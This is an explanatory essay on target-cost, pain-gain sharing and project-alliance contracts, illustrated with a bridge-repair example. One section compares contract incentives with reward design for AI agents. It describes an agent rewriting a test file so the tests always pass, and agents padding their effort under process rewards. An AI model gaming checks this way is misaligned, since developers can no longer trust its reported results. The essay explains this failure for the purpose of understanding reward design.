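# Target-cost and pain-gain sharing contracts, and blended rewards for AI agents

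## Fixed prices, reimbursed costs and the two ways they fail

Under a target-cost contract, a client pays a contractor's actual costs plus a fee, and the two share any overrun or saving against an estimate they agreed beforehand. This lies between a fixed price, where the client pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, and cost reimbursement, where the client pays the actual costs plus a fee. Each of those simpler arrangements gives the contractor some reason to act against the client's interest, and sharing overruns and savings is meant to weaken both reasons. Developers who train AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software) face a similar choice between rewarding the finished result and rewarding the work on the way to it.

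### One bridge deck, priced two ways

Suppose a county has to repair the concrete deck of a small bridge. The crew must break out the concrete that road salt has loosened, clean the steel underneath and pour new concrete. The county agrees to pay a fixed price of $500,000, and the contractor expects to spend $460,000 and make $40,000. Every further dollar the contractor saves is another dollar of profit. It might save $20,000 by finding a faster way to remove the loose concrete, which harms nobody, or the same amount by pouring over some of the loose concrete instead of removing it. The inspector would see a smooth deck of the right thickness in both cases, but the deck with loose concrete underneath would start to break up some winters later.

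Now suppose the county reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fixed fee of $40,000. The contractor no longer gains by pouring over loose concrete, because the county would have paid for its removal. But the contractor also loses nothing by taking five weeks over three weeks' work, or by tearing out sound concrete along with the bad, because the fee stays at $40,000.

These invented figures follow the pattern of real contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives two similar examples. In one, an agency pays $100 million for new software, and a contractor that spends $90 million keeps the remaining $10 million. In the other, an agency estimates the cost of a missile detection system at $10 million and sets a fee of $2 million, which the contractor receives whether it spends more or less than the estimate.

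A third arrangement, time-and-materials, is common when nobody can predict how much work a job will take. The client pays an hourly rate for labour and the actual cost of materials. Under *16.601 Time-and-materials contracts* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that governs US federal purchasing, the hourly rate covers wages, overhead, administrative expenses and profit. The rule states that the contractor has "no positive profit incentive" to control costs or use labour efficiently. If each hour includes some profit, the contractor earns more by working more hours, whereas under a fixed fee extra hours neither raise nor reduce its profit. US federal rules prohibit a fee set as a percentage of cost for much the same reason.

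The FAR therefore requires the government to monitor the contractor's work and to set a ceiling price that the contractor exceeds at its own risk. The ceiling restrains the contractor only when the bill is close to it. In another of the Congressional Research Service's examples, a contractor upgrading a cybersecurity system under a $700,000 ceiling bills $500,000: 1,500 hours at $150, 800 hours at $200, and $115,000 of materials. It could bill about 1,300 more hours at $150 before reaching the ceiling, and only the government's supervision would prevent it.

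These examples show two kinds of failure. *Quality cutting* means reducing costs by lowering quality that the acceptance check does not measure. *Padding* means doing or billing more work than the result needs. Padding need not involve fraud, as the contractor who replaces sound concrete as a precaution has done the work and may believe it was needed.

Governments have recently worried more about padding. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April, made fixed-price contracts with performance-based considerations the default for US federal agencies. It cited about $120 billion in spending commitments on cost-reimbursement consulting contracts alone in fiscal year 2024, and criticized such contracts for giving contractors little incentive to control costs. Contracting officers must now justify any other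 type of contract in writing, and above certain values the agency head must approve it, with exceptions for emergencies and for research and early development. Regulators wrote the order into the procurement rules in July, according to *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026).

Past contracts show why research is an exception. Boeing has reported large losses on fixed-price military development programmes, including a training jet and a refuelling tanker. The Congressional Research Service notes that when such a contract goes badly, the government can also end up without the equipment it needs. A fixed price works best when both sides know what the job is and roughly what it should cost. Even then, it protects the client only against defects that somebody can detect.

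### What the client cannot see

Economists call the relationship between the county and its contractor an agency relationship. Ross (1973) defined this as a relationship in which one party, the *agent*, acts for another, the *principal*, in some domain of decisions. A patient is likewise the principal of a doctor, shareholders of managers, and a landlord of a sharecropper. The principal first sets how the agent will be paid, and the agent then decides what to do.

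The trouble comes from unequal information, which Arrow (1984) divided into two types in *The Economics of Agency*. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. With *hidden information*, the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. Economists usually call hidden action *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a fire policy makes the owner of a building less careful and in the worst case gives the owner a reason to burn it down. Hidden information is also called *private information*.

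Arrow added the condition that the agent's action must affect the outcome without completely determining it, since otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. If bad workmanship were the only cause of cracks in a bridge deck, the county could wait for cracks and bill the contractor. But decks also crack because of frost, heavy lorries and flaws in the original design, so a crack is only weak evidence of bad workmanship.

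A model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole has both problems in one line. In the notation of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, the cost of a project is

C = β − e

where β is what the job would cost this particular firm if it made no special effort, and e is the saving it achieves by trying. The client sees C and neither of the other two. Say the bridge repair comes in at $460,000. It may have been a $480,000 job on which the contractor worked hard to save $20,000, or a $460,000 job on which it did not try at all. An audit of the accounts cannot separate the two, because the receipts add up correctly either way.

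Effort is also a burden on the firm's manager, and in the model each further dollar of savings takes more trouble to find than the one before. Under a fixed price the manager keeps the whole saving, so keeps looking until the next dollar saved would take more than a dollar's worth of trouble, which is the efficient amount of effort. Under full reimbursement the manager keeps none of the saving and sets e to zero. Real contractors still make some effort under reimbursement. Arrow pointed out that professional ethics and reputation supply much of the motivation that payment rules don't, and a firm that wants the contract for the next bridge has reason to make an effort on this one. The model is still right about the direction of the incentive, and it explains why a client might dislike reimbursement even when every invoice is honest.

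The argument so far favors fixed prices, but they can put quality at risk. A fixed price would be safe enough for quality if the client could write every aspect of it into the contract and prove any breach in court, but most contracts are *incomplete*. *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, defines an incomplete contract as one that does not specify everything that matters to the parties in a way a court can enforce. For example, a county can specify the thickness of the concrete, but it is harder to specify how carefully a worker with a hammer should listen for hollow spots.

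The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a conflict that arises when buyers discover a good's quality only after purchase. The client wants both low cost and high quality but has only one instrument, the rule for reimbursing costs. A rule that strongly rewards saving also rewards savings made by cutting quality. The conflict eases when buyers can judge quality beforehand, because a seller of poor goods sells fewer of them and the client can tie part of the payment to sales. A county buying a bridge deck can't use sales this way, because it buys only one and learns its quality afterward.

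### The same difficulty in training AI agents

An AI developer who wants an agent to repair software is in a position similar to the county's. The developer can check whether the repaired program passes its tests, but cannot easily check whether the repair is good or whether the agent needed four hundred steps to make it.

The developer's counterpart to payment is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a score and changes so as to score higher in future. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a *policy* as a function that maps each situation to a probability for every available action. A language model is itself the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, which for a software agent includes the files it opened, the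 commands it ran and the changes it made. The *reward* is the number the developer's scoring procedure gives the attempt. An *outcome reward* depends only on the finished result, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, while a *process reward* is given for individual steps.

Many developers turn rewards into learning by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times. The training program scores each attempt and computes its *advantage*:

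advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and *RePO* (2025) points out that the model then has nothing to learn from.

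With an outcome reward, GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, regardless of which step produced the success. The training program therefore uses the same rule to raise the probability of the crucial correction and of the twenty pointless searches before it.

An agent might learn to cheat in this way. Suppose the bug is hard, and seven of the eight attempts fail without cheating. In the eighth, the model changes the test file so that the test always passes. This attempt receives a reward of 1 and an advantage of about 2.6, higher than either success had in the earlier case, because it is the only success in its group. The cheat is then the only behaviour in the group that training makes more likely. This is *gaming the final check*, which means obtaining the outcome reward without achieving what the task was meant to achieve. It is like pouring new concrete over loose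 concrete. It can happen without any intention to deceive if the cheat can pass the check and an attempt happens to stumble on it.

A developer might respond by rewarding the work itself. Suppose the scoring procedure gives 0.1 for every check the agent runs on its own code, because careful programmers check their work. Four attempts at a bug run 3, 5, 8 and 12 checks, and none of them fixes it. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, with an average of 0.7. The two attempts with the most checks score above average, so training makes their behaviour more likely even though both failed. After enough rounds, the agent may run dozens of checks and learn nothing from them. This is *effort inflation*, which is growth in an agent's tokens, turns or tool calls without a matching gain in the result. The closest parallel among contracts is the hourly rate, under which a contractor can earn more by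 padding the hours.

The standard version of GRPO can cause effort inflation even when nothing rewards activity, because it averages the training signal over the length of each attempt. In Lambert's example of two attempts with equal advantages, each token receives a signal of 0.25 in the four-token attempt and 0.14 in the seven-token one. This favours shorter successes, but it also means that long failures are corrected less per token than short ones, which can teach a model to ramble when it is stuck. A variant called Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, and *OR Else* (2026) credits it with better token efficiency.

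An agent trained on an outcome reward alone differs from a fixed-price contractor in one important way. The contractor pays for its own labour and so has a strong reason not to waste it, whereas the developer pays for the agent's tokens. The agent is therefore more like a contractor who receives a fixed fee for passing the inspection and also has all its costs reimbursed, and it can show both failures at once.

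The obvious remedy is to mix the two kinds of payment. A contractor who keeps half of every saving gains half as much from using bad concrete as he would under a fixed price, and he pays for half of every wasted hour, which he would not do under full reimbursement. A developer can likewise add a process reward to the outcome reward, or deduct something for effort. The contractor's mixture cannot remove both failures, because moving away from a fixed price gives him some reason to pad the work, and moving away from reimbursement gives him some reason to cut quality. It is worth having only if the two harms together are smaller than the harm at either extreme. An agent trained on outcomes alone may have room to reduce both failures, but a developer who measures only the pass rate, or only the number of tokens, will not be able to tell.

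## How a target-cost contract divides overruns and savings

A target-cost contract sets the mixture of the two kinds of payment with a single number, the contractor's share of each unit of overrun or saving. The client reimburses the actual cost and adds a fee that depends on how that cost compares with the target:

fee paid = target fee + s × (target cost − actual cost)

where s is the contractor's share. Suppose the two sides agree on a target cost of 100, a target fee of 8 and s = 0.5, in whatever units suit the job. If the work costs 90, the contractor keeps half of the saving of 10, so its fee is 8 + 5 = 13 and the client pays 90 + 13 = 103. If the work costs 110, the contractor loses half of the overrun, its fee falls to 3 and the client pays 113. With s = 1 the client would pay 108 in both cases, which is a fixed price. With s = 0 the fee would stay at 8, as it does under full reimbursement.

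The client gets the other half of any saving, so it also gains by helping the contractor cut costs. A county might close the whole bridge for a fortnight instead of one lane for a month if that let the crew work faster, and it would get half of the saving. Under a fixed price, the contractor would keep all of it. NEC's *The use of target cost contracts for building works in Hong Kong* presents this common interest as the main benefit of target-cost contracts.

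### One contract from tender to final payment

NEC publishes a family of standard contracts that began as the New Engineering Contract. Its main construction contract, now in its fourth edition (NEC4), offers six ways of pricing the work. NEC describes Option A as a lump sum, Option E as reimbursing costs, and Option C as a target contract between the two. Pountney (2025), in *Target Cost contracts compared*, calls Option C dominant among British target-cost contracts.

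Suppose a British county council uses Option C to repair the bridge deck. The contractor prices each job on a list called the activity schedule, and the sum of those prices becomes the target. According to NEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the contract's term for this sum is the "total of the Prices", and "target cost" is a colloquial name. Unlike the target in the formula above, this one includes the contractor's fee, so a contractor that expects to spend £500,000 and wants a 10% fee would offer a target of £550,000.

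Each month the project manager, who acts for the council, forecasts what the contractor will have paid out by the next assessment date. The council pays that amount plus the 10%. It pays only for *Defined Cost*, the kinds of cost that the contract lists, less any *Disallowed Cost*, which the contractor bears alone. The contractor covers everything else, including most head-office overheads, from its fee. Pinsent Masons' *How target cost contracts can reduce risk of cost and time over-runs* points out that the contractor need not finance the job, or charge the client for doing so, because the money arrives at about the rate the contractor spends it.

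Suppose the crew finds badly corroded steel that no reasonable contractor would have allowed for. Option C treats this as a *compensation event*, an event that changes the target because the client bears the risk. If the extra work is expected to cost £30,000, the target rises by £33,000 to £583,000. Severe weather can also count, and an optional clause adjusts the target for inflation. In three Hong Kong pilot projects, weather alone accounted for compensation events worth 2% to 4% of the original target, according to the Hong Kong government's guide for its project offices, the Development Bureau's *Practice Notes for New Engineering Contract (NEC)* (2023).

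These adjustments matter to the contractor because, with an equal split, each pound added to the target is worth 50p to it. Pinsent Masons reports that project managers often put off pricing an event until the contractor has done the work, then change the target by the amount the contractor spent. This avoids an argument, but it removes the incentive to save money on that part of the job, because there is no overrun or saving left to share. The client just reimburses whatever the contractor spends.

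Suppose instead that the council prices the event promptly, and the contractor then finishes all the work for a Defined Cost of £500,000, which is £30,000 less than expected. With its 10% fee, the contractor has received £550,000. That is £33,000 below the target, so the council pays it half the difference, £16,500. The contractor ends up with £66,500 above its Defined Cost, compared with the £53,000 fee it would have had if it had saved nothing.

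The £30,000 saving therefore earned the contractor £13,500, which is 45% of the saving rather than 50%, because the fee is a percentage of cost and shrinks when cost does. If s is the contractor's share and f is the fee percentage, then for each further pound of cost the contractor loses s × (1 + f) through the share and gains f through the fee, here 55p and 10p. The correction is small in this example, but it becomes important when the share is low.

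Built Intelligence's *NEC4 Option C* explains that the project manager calculates the share twice, first at completion from forecasts and later from the final figures. Under the Hong Kong edition of the contract, if a forecast before completion shows an overrun, the client deducts the contractor's share of it from the next monthly payment.

The Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT), whose contracts are well established among private British clients, now has a rival form, the Target Cost Contract 2024. It pays "Allowable Cost", which it defines narrowly instead of relying on a separate category of Disallowed Cost, plus a "Contract Fee". The fee may be a percentage or a lump sum that changes only when the target does. With a lump sum, the contractor's true share equals the stated share because spending more brings no extra fee. The parties may divide any overrun or saving at each interim payment or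 only at the end. Pountney notes that dividing it monthly requires keeping the target up to date, including for delay claims, which the two sides traditionally fight over at the end of the job.

### What open books show

Under Option C, unlike under a fixed price, the council needs to know what the contractor paid for concrete, because every receipt changes the bill. Suppose the contractor charges the council £10,000 for labourers who worked on another site. Leaving the fee aside, the contractor receives £10,000 and loses £5,000 through its share, so it still gains £5,000, half the false charge.

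Target-cost contracts therefore give the client a right to inspect the contractor's accounts, known as *open-book* accounting. Kings (2015), in *Setting & managing target contracts*, a workshop for NEC users, recommends preparing the audit before work starts. The two sides first agree what the contract allows, then study how the contractor records costs on site and in its office, and agree how to close any gaps between the two. They then choose what to check and do a trial run with a dummy payment certificate. Kings suggests a full audit in the first two months and keeping some later checks random. Useful checks include whether supplier discounts reach the client and how the contractor charges for transfers within its own company.

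Checking everything would be expensive, so Hong Kong's project offices may check only a sample of items below HK$300,000, except for payments for staff, insurance or subcontractors. The Development Bureau also warns that a contractor might inflate subcontract prices for its own benefit. Confirming that the invoice and payment are genuine would not reveal this, so an auditor also has to check how the contractor chose the subcontractor and whether the price was competitive.

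Open-book accounting does little to reveal padding, because time sheets can show that a crew spent five weeks on the bridge but not that three would have been enough. Kings lists excessive waste and poor management of resources among the categories of Disallowed Cost, but Pinsent Masons stresses that NEC contracts have no general ground for disallowing costs caused by inefficiency. The contractor is supposed to bear its share of those costs instead. Some project managers nevertheless cite incomplete records to disallow costs and reduce an overspend, which makes the audit a way to renegotiate the price.

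Many clients are surprised by how the contract treats defects. King explains in *NEC 3 and Target Cost Contracts*, a lawyer's guide to the previous edition, that the client pays for correcting defects before completion but not afterwards. The client doesn't pay at all if the defect arose because the contractor ignored a restriction on how to do the work. Suppose the contractor discovers loose concrete that would cost £10,000 to replace. Leaving the fee aside again, the contractor bears £5,000 if it replaces the concrete before completion and £10,000 if it does so afterwards, so it has a reason to look for defects early. It also has less reason to hide the problem than a fixed-price contractor, who would bear the full £10,000 at either time, though it still pays nothing if it hides the problem and nobody ever finds it.

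Clients used to fixed prices dislike paying for a contractor's mistakes. King cites one study that put the median cost of rework at about 4% of project cost, and an Australian study that found average direct costs of 6.4% of the contract value and indirect costs of 5.9%. Some clients on large infrastructure projects have therefore amended the contract to disallow costs that follow from a breach or that the contractor did not incur "reasonably and properly". King objects that contractors will add the expected cost of rework elsewhere in their prices, which seems likely. King also doubts that contractors would still have a reason to keep rework down. This is less convincing, because a contractor that bears the whole cost of rework has more reason to avoid it. Such a contractor also has more reason to conceal rework, which is the greater danger.

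### Ceilings and the American contracts

US federal agencies use the same formula in two kinds of contract, which differ mainly in what happens when costs move far from the target. Under FAR's *16.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026), a *fixed-price incentive* contract has a price ceiling, and the contractor absorbs any cost above it. The parties negotiate the ceiling at the outset, along with a target cost, a target profit and a sharing formula. The contractor's accounting system must be good enough to support the final negotiation of costs.

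Put a ceiling of 115 on the earlier example. At the target the client pays 108, so the price can rise by 7 before it reaches the ceiling. Each further unit of cost raises the price only by the client's share, 0.5, so it takes an overrun of 14 to use up those 7 units:

(115 − 108) ÷ 0.5 + 100 = 114

This cost of 114 is the *point of total assumption*, above which the contractor bears every further unit of cost. At 114 the contractor still makes a profit of 1. If the work costs 120, the client pays 115 and the contractor loses 5. Without the ceiling, the price would be 118 and the contractor would lose 2.

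A *cost-plus-incentive-fee* contract sets a minimum and maximum fee but doesn't cap the total price. Suppose the fee in the example can't fall below 2 or rise above 14. It reaches the minimum at a cost of 112 and the maximum at a cost of 88. Outside that range the fee no longer changes with cost, so the contract works like a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee. Once costs pass 112, the fee therefore gives the contractor no reason to limit the overrun.

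Private American construction often uses a third arrangement, the *guaranteed maximum price*. In its basic form, the client pays actual cost plus a fixed fee, up to a limit, and keeps any savings. If the fee is 8 and the maximum is 115, the contractor gains nothing by cutting costs that are below 107, and it pays all costs above 107. In some versions the client and contractor share the savings, which makes the contract similar to a target-cost contract with a cap.

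The table gives the amount the contractor gains by saving one more unit at different levels of cost, using the figures above.

| Actual cost | Fixed-price incentive, ceiling 115 | Cost-plus-incentive-fee, fee from 2 to 14 | Guaranteed maximum price of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 109 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 113 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 120 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A contractor responds to the final cost it expects, which may be far from the target. If it learns halfway through that the job will cost about 120, the agreed share of 0.5 no longer describes what it stands to gain or lose from further changes in cost under any of the three contracts.

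For fixed-price incentive contracts, the US defence department long recommended starting negotiations from an equal split and a ceiling at 120% of target cost. DFARS PGI's *PGI 216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, guidance for the department's contracting officers, explains that the target should be a cost the contractor is as likely to beat as to exceed, so that the two sides share the risk equally, and that the contractor should be very likely to finish below the ceiling. With a target cost of 100 and a target profit of 8, these terms would put the point of total assumption at 124. The contractor would already have lost its whole profit at a cost of 116, before the ceiling took effect.

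The guidance also warns against copying the 120% without thought. Suppose fixed-price subcontracts make up half of the target cost. The main contractor runs little risk on that half, so a ceiling 20% above the target allows an overrun of about 40% on the other half, where the cost is uncertain. A lower ceiling would suit such a contract better.

The two figures still appear in the codified rule, DFARS's *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026). But contracting officers have used a different text since 16 March, when DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026) took effect. That text omits the figures and refers officers to separate guidance.

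The wider American shift to fixed prices affects federal cost-plus-incentive-fee and fixed-price incentive contracts differently. In *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) require the agency head to approve a justification for cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts worth at least $100 million at the defence department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. They expressly exempt fixed-price incentive contracts only if the incentives depend solely on factors other than cost, so it is somewhat unclear whether the ordinary kind, which shares overruns, is also exempt. According to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026), agencies will probably make more use of the exempt kind.

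### Setting the share ranges

NEC contracts can produce similar effects with *share ranges*, which assign the contractor a different percentage at different distances from the target. The Hong Kong government normally splits all savings equally with the contractor, along with any overrun up to 10% of the target, and the contractor bears any overrun beyond that. On a target of HK$100 million, a contractor whose costs and fee come to HK$115 million bears half of the first HK$10 million of overrun and all of the remaining HK$5 million. It therefore receives HK$105 million, which is the most the government will pay unless the target changes.

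The Development Bureau argues that the cap limits the government's risk and gives the contractor a stronger reason to control costs. The incentive is stronger only for a contractor near or beyond the 110% mark. The cap also makes delays in updating the target more serious. A contractor that has reached the cap may have to pay for extra work itself for months while the two sides settle a compensation event that would raise the target.

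Jon Broome, a consultant who studied how practitioners set shares between 1998 and 2000, gives the main argument against such caps in an article for Built Intelligence. A contractor with too much at stake may stop trying to reduce costs and instead fight to move them to the client through compensation events, or cut corners on other parts of the job. If it becomes insolvent, the whole risk returns to the client. Broome therefore asks which side can better afford a large, unforeseeable overrun. A big public client should usually take most of it and leave the contractor perhaps 20%, so the contractor still has some reason to economise. A small client that hires a large firm may be right to insist on a cap.

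The Channel Tunnel Rail Link, a high-speed railway in south-east England, took the first approach. On its large civil engineering contracts, the client removed unexpected ground conditions from the list of compensation events, so the target did not rise when contractors encountered them. In exchange, the client paid 75% of any overrun until costs reached 120% of the target, and 90% beyond that. The contractors paid the rest. Hong Kong's officials considered similar share ranges but decided not to recommend them until they had more experience.

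For smaller overruns and savings, the kind both sides can foresee, Built Intelligence's article recommends giving the contractor half or more if it controls most of the risks, and a smaller share if it controls fewer. For large savings, Broome's rule of thumb, which he calls a gut feeling, is that a typical contractor will not look for further savings if it keeps less than 20% of them. He says savings become large somewhere between 5% and 10% of the target. American research found savings concentrated below 5%, with a second peak at 10%, and people in the industry took anything larger as a sign that the target was too generous.

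Broome also describes a client that proposed, for a group of contracts, to make the contractors pay for all overruns, split the first 5% of savings equally with them and keep any savings beyond that. He predicted that the contractors would pad the target with risk allowances before agreeing to it, and would then have no reason to save more than 5%. An NEC percentage fee would make the incentive even worse than he suggests, because a contractor on a 10% fee would lose 10p of fee for every pound it saved beyond the 5%, and so would be better off spending the money.

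The same interaction between fee and share can help two sides that cannot quite agree on a target. In Broome's example, the client thinks a job should cost £1 million, the contractor thinks £1.05 million, and the fee is 10%. They set the target at £1 million and give the contractor a 10% share of the first 5% of overrun. For each extra pound of cost in that range, the contractor gains 10p in fee and loses 11p through the share, so its profit is almost the same whichever estimate turns out to be right. A share of zero would be less neutral, because the contractor would gain 10p for every extra pound it spent.

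## How project alliances pay their members

A target-cost contract covers one contractor, but most large projects need several firms, and one firm's work often determines how much another has to spend. Suppose the county hires both a designer and a contractor for its bridge repair. The designer could spend an extra $10,000 on surveys and save the contractor $50,000 of unnecessary demolition. A designer on a fixed price would lose that $10,000, while the contractor and the county would share the saving. A *project alliance* puts the owner, designers and builders under one agreement with one target cost, so that they all gain when the total cost falls.

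### One agreement and few rights to sue

Infrastructure BC's *Alliance Framework* describes the alliances that the Canadian province of British Columbia uses for its riskier projects. It expects two to five firms to join the owner in a single project team, which gives each job to the best candidate regardless of employer. A leadership group, typically two senior people from the owner and one from each firm, directs the team, and its decisions must be unanimous. The owner makes a few decisions alone, such as what the finished asset must be able to do, but it can't decide alone how much they change the target.

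The members are also collectively responsible for the work. Suppose the designer puts a joint in the wrong place and the contractor has to rebuild part of the deck. Under ordinary contracts, somebody would claim the cost from the designer. Alliance members give up such claims, and the cost of rebuilding counts towards the total they share. They can sue each other only for *wilful default*, which usually covers insolvency, fraud, failure to pay one another and deliberate, reckless breaches. The definition in the Commonwealth of Australia's *Guidance Note 3, Key Risk Areas and Trade-Offs* (2015) excludes anything a member does in good faith, even if it is negligent.

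The waiver applies to everyone, but Jones points out in *Project Alliances*, a 2001 legal review, that the owner gives up more, because the firms do most of the work. The waiver also complicates insurance, since a designer's usual policy pays only when the designer is liable. If one firm can't pay its part of an overrun, the other firms do not owe the money.

Members of an alliance share more risks than the parties to an ordinary target-cost contract. Under NEC's Option C, the target rises if the contractor finds corroded steel that no reasonable contractor would have allowed for. In an alliance, the target normally stays the same whether or not anyone could have foreseen the corrosion, and everybody shares the extra cost. The exceptions are events whose risk the members agreed beforehand to leave with the owner.

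### From a North Sea oil field to Sydney's sewers

Oil companies developed the method before governments took it up. BP had known about the Andrew field in the North Sea since 1974, but in the early 1990s it estimated that development under its usual contracts would cost £450 million, too much to be worthwhile. According to CMS's *Origins of Alliancing* (2005), BP chose seven contractors for their approach and attitude instead of their prices, and the whole team then worked out a target cost. They settled on £373 million (Backman, 1996, *Collective effort drives down cost of shelved Andrew development*). The contractors would receive 54% of any saving and bear at most £27 million of any overrun.

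The field began producing oil six months early. Knott (1996), in *Watching the World Downstream aims to cut 'unnecessary' costs*, put the saving at £83 million, which would give the contractors about £45 million. Some of the saving may have come from a generous target, although BP called the target tight.

Two Australian oil and gas projects, Wandoo and East Spar, adopted the method in 1994, and Australian governments began using it for public works later that decade. Sydney Water formed an alliance to build the Northside Storage Tunnel, which keeps sewage out of Sydney Harbour after heavy rain, because it wanted the tunnel finished before the 2000 Olympics. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Guide to Alliance Contracting* (2015) counts about A$30 billion of public alliances, including some still at the planning stage. It also cites a 2014 Productivity Commission report, which found that governments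 had grown wary of alliances because the final cost was so uncertain.

### Three limbs of payment

An alliance pays each firm in three parts, which practitioners call limbs. *Limb 1* reimburses direct project costs, such as wages, materials and site offices. Infrastructure BC counts mistakes, rework and wasted effort among these costs, as long as the firm actually incurred them. This is more generous than Option C, under which the contractor bears Disallowed Cost alone. The Infrastructure Client Group's *Guidance on implementing Alliancing using NEC3 contracts* (2016), written for British clients who form an alliance through separate contracts with each firm, explains why an owner might give up the protection of Disallowed Cost. The more costs a firm bears alone, the more it will look after its own costs instead of the alliance's. The guidance relies on peer pressure to reduce waste.

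Limb 1 must not contain any profit, because if it did, a firm would earn more by spending more. Jones describes an Australian mining contract from 1991 in which the contractor had hidden profit in its estimates of direct cost. The client grew suspicious and made the contractor tender for the remaining work. The tender was lower than the contractor's own cost estimate. The client ended the contract, the contractor sued for its lost profits, and the court found for the client.

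*Limb 2* is a fee for head-office overheads and normal profit, either a fixed sum or a percentage of limb 1. *Limb 3* is the firm's share of the gain or pain. The owner normally takes half of any difference between the final cost and the target, and the firms divide the other half in proportion to their limb 2 fees. A firm that earns a fifth of all the fees therefore takes 10% of any overrun or saving.

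When shares are this small, a percentage fee can remove a firm's incentive to control costs. A 10% fee almost cancels a 10% share, as it did in Broome's example, so the firm would lose only $1 by spending an extra $100, and a firm with a slightly smaller share would gain. With a fixed fee, the firm with the 10% share would lose $10. Infrastructure BC still treats a percentage fee as normal. Many British clients avoid the problem by limiting or removing the profit that firms earn on turnover, so that firms have to earn their profit through limb 3. This also discourages firms from competing with each other for more of the work.

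### The cap on pain

Alliances usually cap a firm's pain at its limb 2 fee. In the worst case, the firm recovers its direct costs but none of its overheads, and it earns no profit. If the owner and the firms split overruns equally, the firms reach the cap when the overrun is twice their fee. With a target of $100 million that includes a fixed fee of $12 million, they reach it at a final cost of $124 million.

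Firms justify the cap by pointing out that an alliance exposes them to risks an owner would normally bear. The Commonwealth of Australia replies that the owner also takes on construction risks that a fixed-price contractor would bear, so by the same reasoning the owner deserves a cap too. Infrastructure BC makes the better argument that a firm that can't lose more than its fee will be more willing to try a promising but uncertain method, and has no reason to withdraw people from a project in trouble, as a fixed-price contractor facing a large loss might.

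But a firm that keeps its people on the project may have no reason to use them economically. Once the forecast cost passes $124 million, the firms are in the same position as a contractor whose incentive fee has fallen to its minimum, because the owner keeps any saving that doesn't bring the cost back below that figure. The firms still have reputations to protect, and the owner still has seats in the leadership group, but the group's decisions must be unanimous and only the owner now has money at stake. The Commonwealth of Australia therefore no longer recommends an automatic cap and tells owners to decide for each project. A cap can still help the owner, since firms that know their losses are limited may include less money for risks in the target.

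### Turning safety and disruption into money

Firms that share only in cost savings have a reason to cut quality, so alliances also pay for other results. The owner picks a few goals, sets a minimum acceptable result for each, and then rewards better results and penalizes worse ones. The Commonwealth of Australia recommends at most six goals. The reward should match what the better result is worth to the owner, with no reward where the minimum is good enough. The Commonwealth also advises against paying for things like "alliance health", which may help a project but is too far removed from what the owner wants to buy.

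The Northside tunnel alliance graded its performance on each goal as poor, business as usual, best practice or outstanding. For safety, the environment and community relations, it graded both the results and how the team achieved them, because Sydney Water did not want to reward good results that came from luck or bad practice, such as a year without injuries on a site where nobody inspects the scaffolding.

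The National Museum of Australia had a fixed opening date, so the alliance that built it set a large penalty for finishing late and no reward for finishing early. An independent panel checked that the building followed the architects' design, and a separate pool of money rewarded good workmanship, safety and the employment of Indigenous people. The owner of a motorway project at the Port of Brisbane planned to judge its alliance partly on how well it kept existing traffic moving.

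Giving each goal the right weight is difficult. The New South Wales Auditor-General found that the Northside alliance may have put its deadline ahead of other goals, including community consultation.

### A bonus pool or a changing share

The owner can pay for these results from a separate pool or by changing the firms' share of savings and overruns. The National Academies' *Australian Commercial Framework and Gainshare/Painshare Examples* reprints a simple comparison from an earlier edition of the Australian guide. In the example, the target is $100 million, with $88 million for direct costs and $12 million for the fee. A single score covers everything other than cost, with 100 for very good work, 0 for business as usual and −50 for poor work.

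In the first model, the owner and the firms split savings and overruns equally. The owner separately pays the firms $2 million for a score of 100 and charges them $2 million for a score of −50. The second model has no pool for these payments, and the score instead sets how savings and overruns are split. The firms keep 75% of any saving if the score is 100, 50% if it is 0 and 25% if it is −50. They bear 25% of any overrun if the score is 100, 50% if it is 0 and 75% if it is −50.

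The table gives the firms' gain or pain in millions of dollars, on top of their fee. The original example doesn't cover a final cost of $100 million, or very good work at $125 million, so the rows for those cases apply the same rules to them.

| Final cost | Other results | Separate pool | Changing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Very good | +7 | +7.5 |
| 90 | Poor | +3 | +2.5 |
| 100 | Very good | +2 | 0 |
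| 100 | Poor | −2 | 0 |
| 125 | Very good | −10.5 | −6.25 |
| 125 | Poor | −14.5 (−12 with a cap) | −18.75 (−12 with a cap) |

With a separate pool and no cap, very good work is always worth $4 million more to the firms than poor work. With a changing share, the difference is $5 million when they save $10 million and nothing when they finish exactly on target. Good work under a changing share can also reduce the firms' share of an overrun, but it can't earn them anything unless the project saves money.

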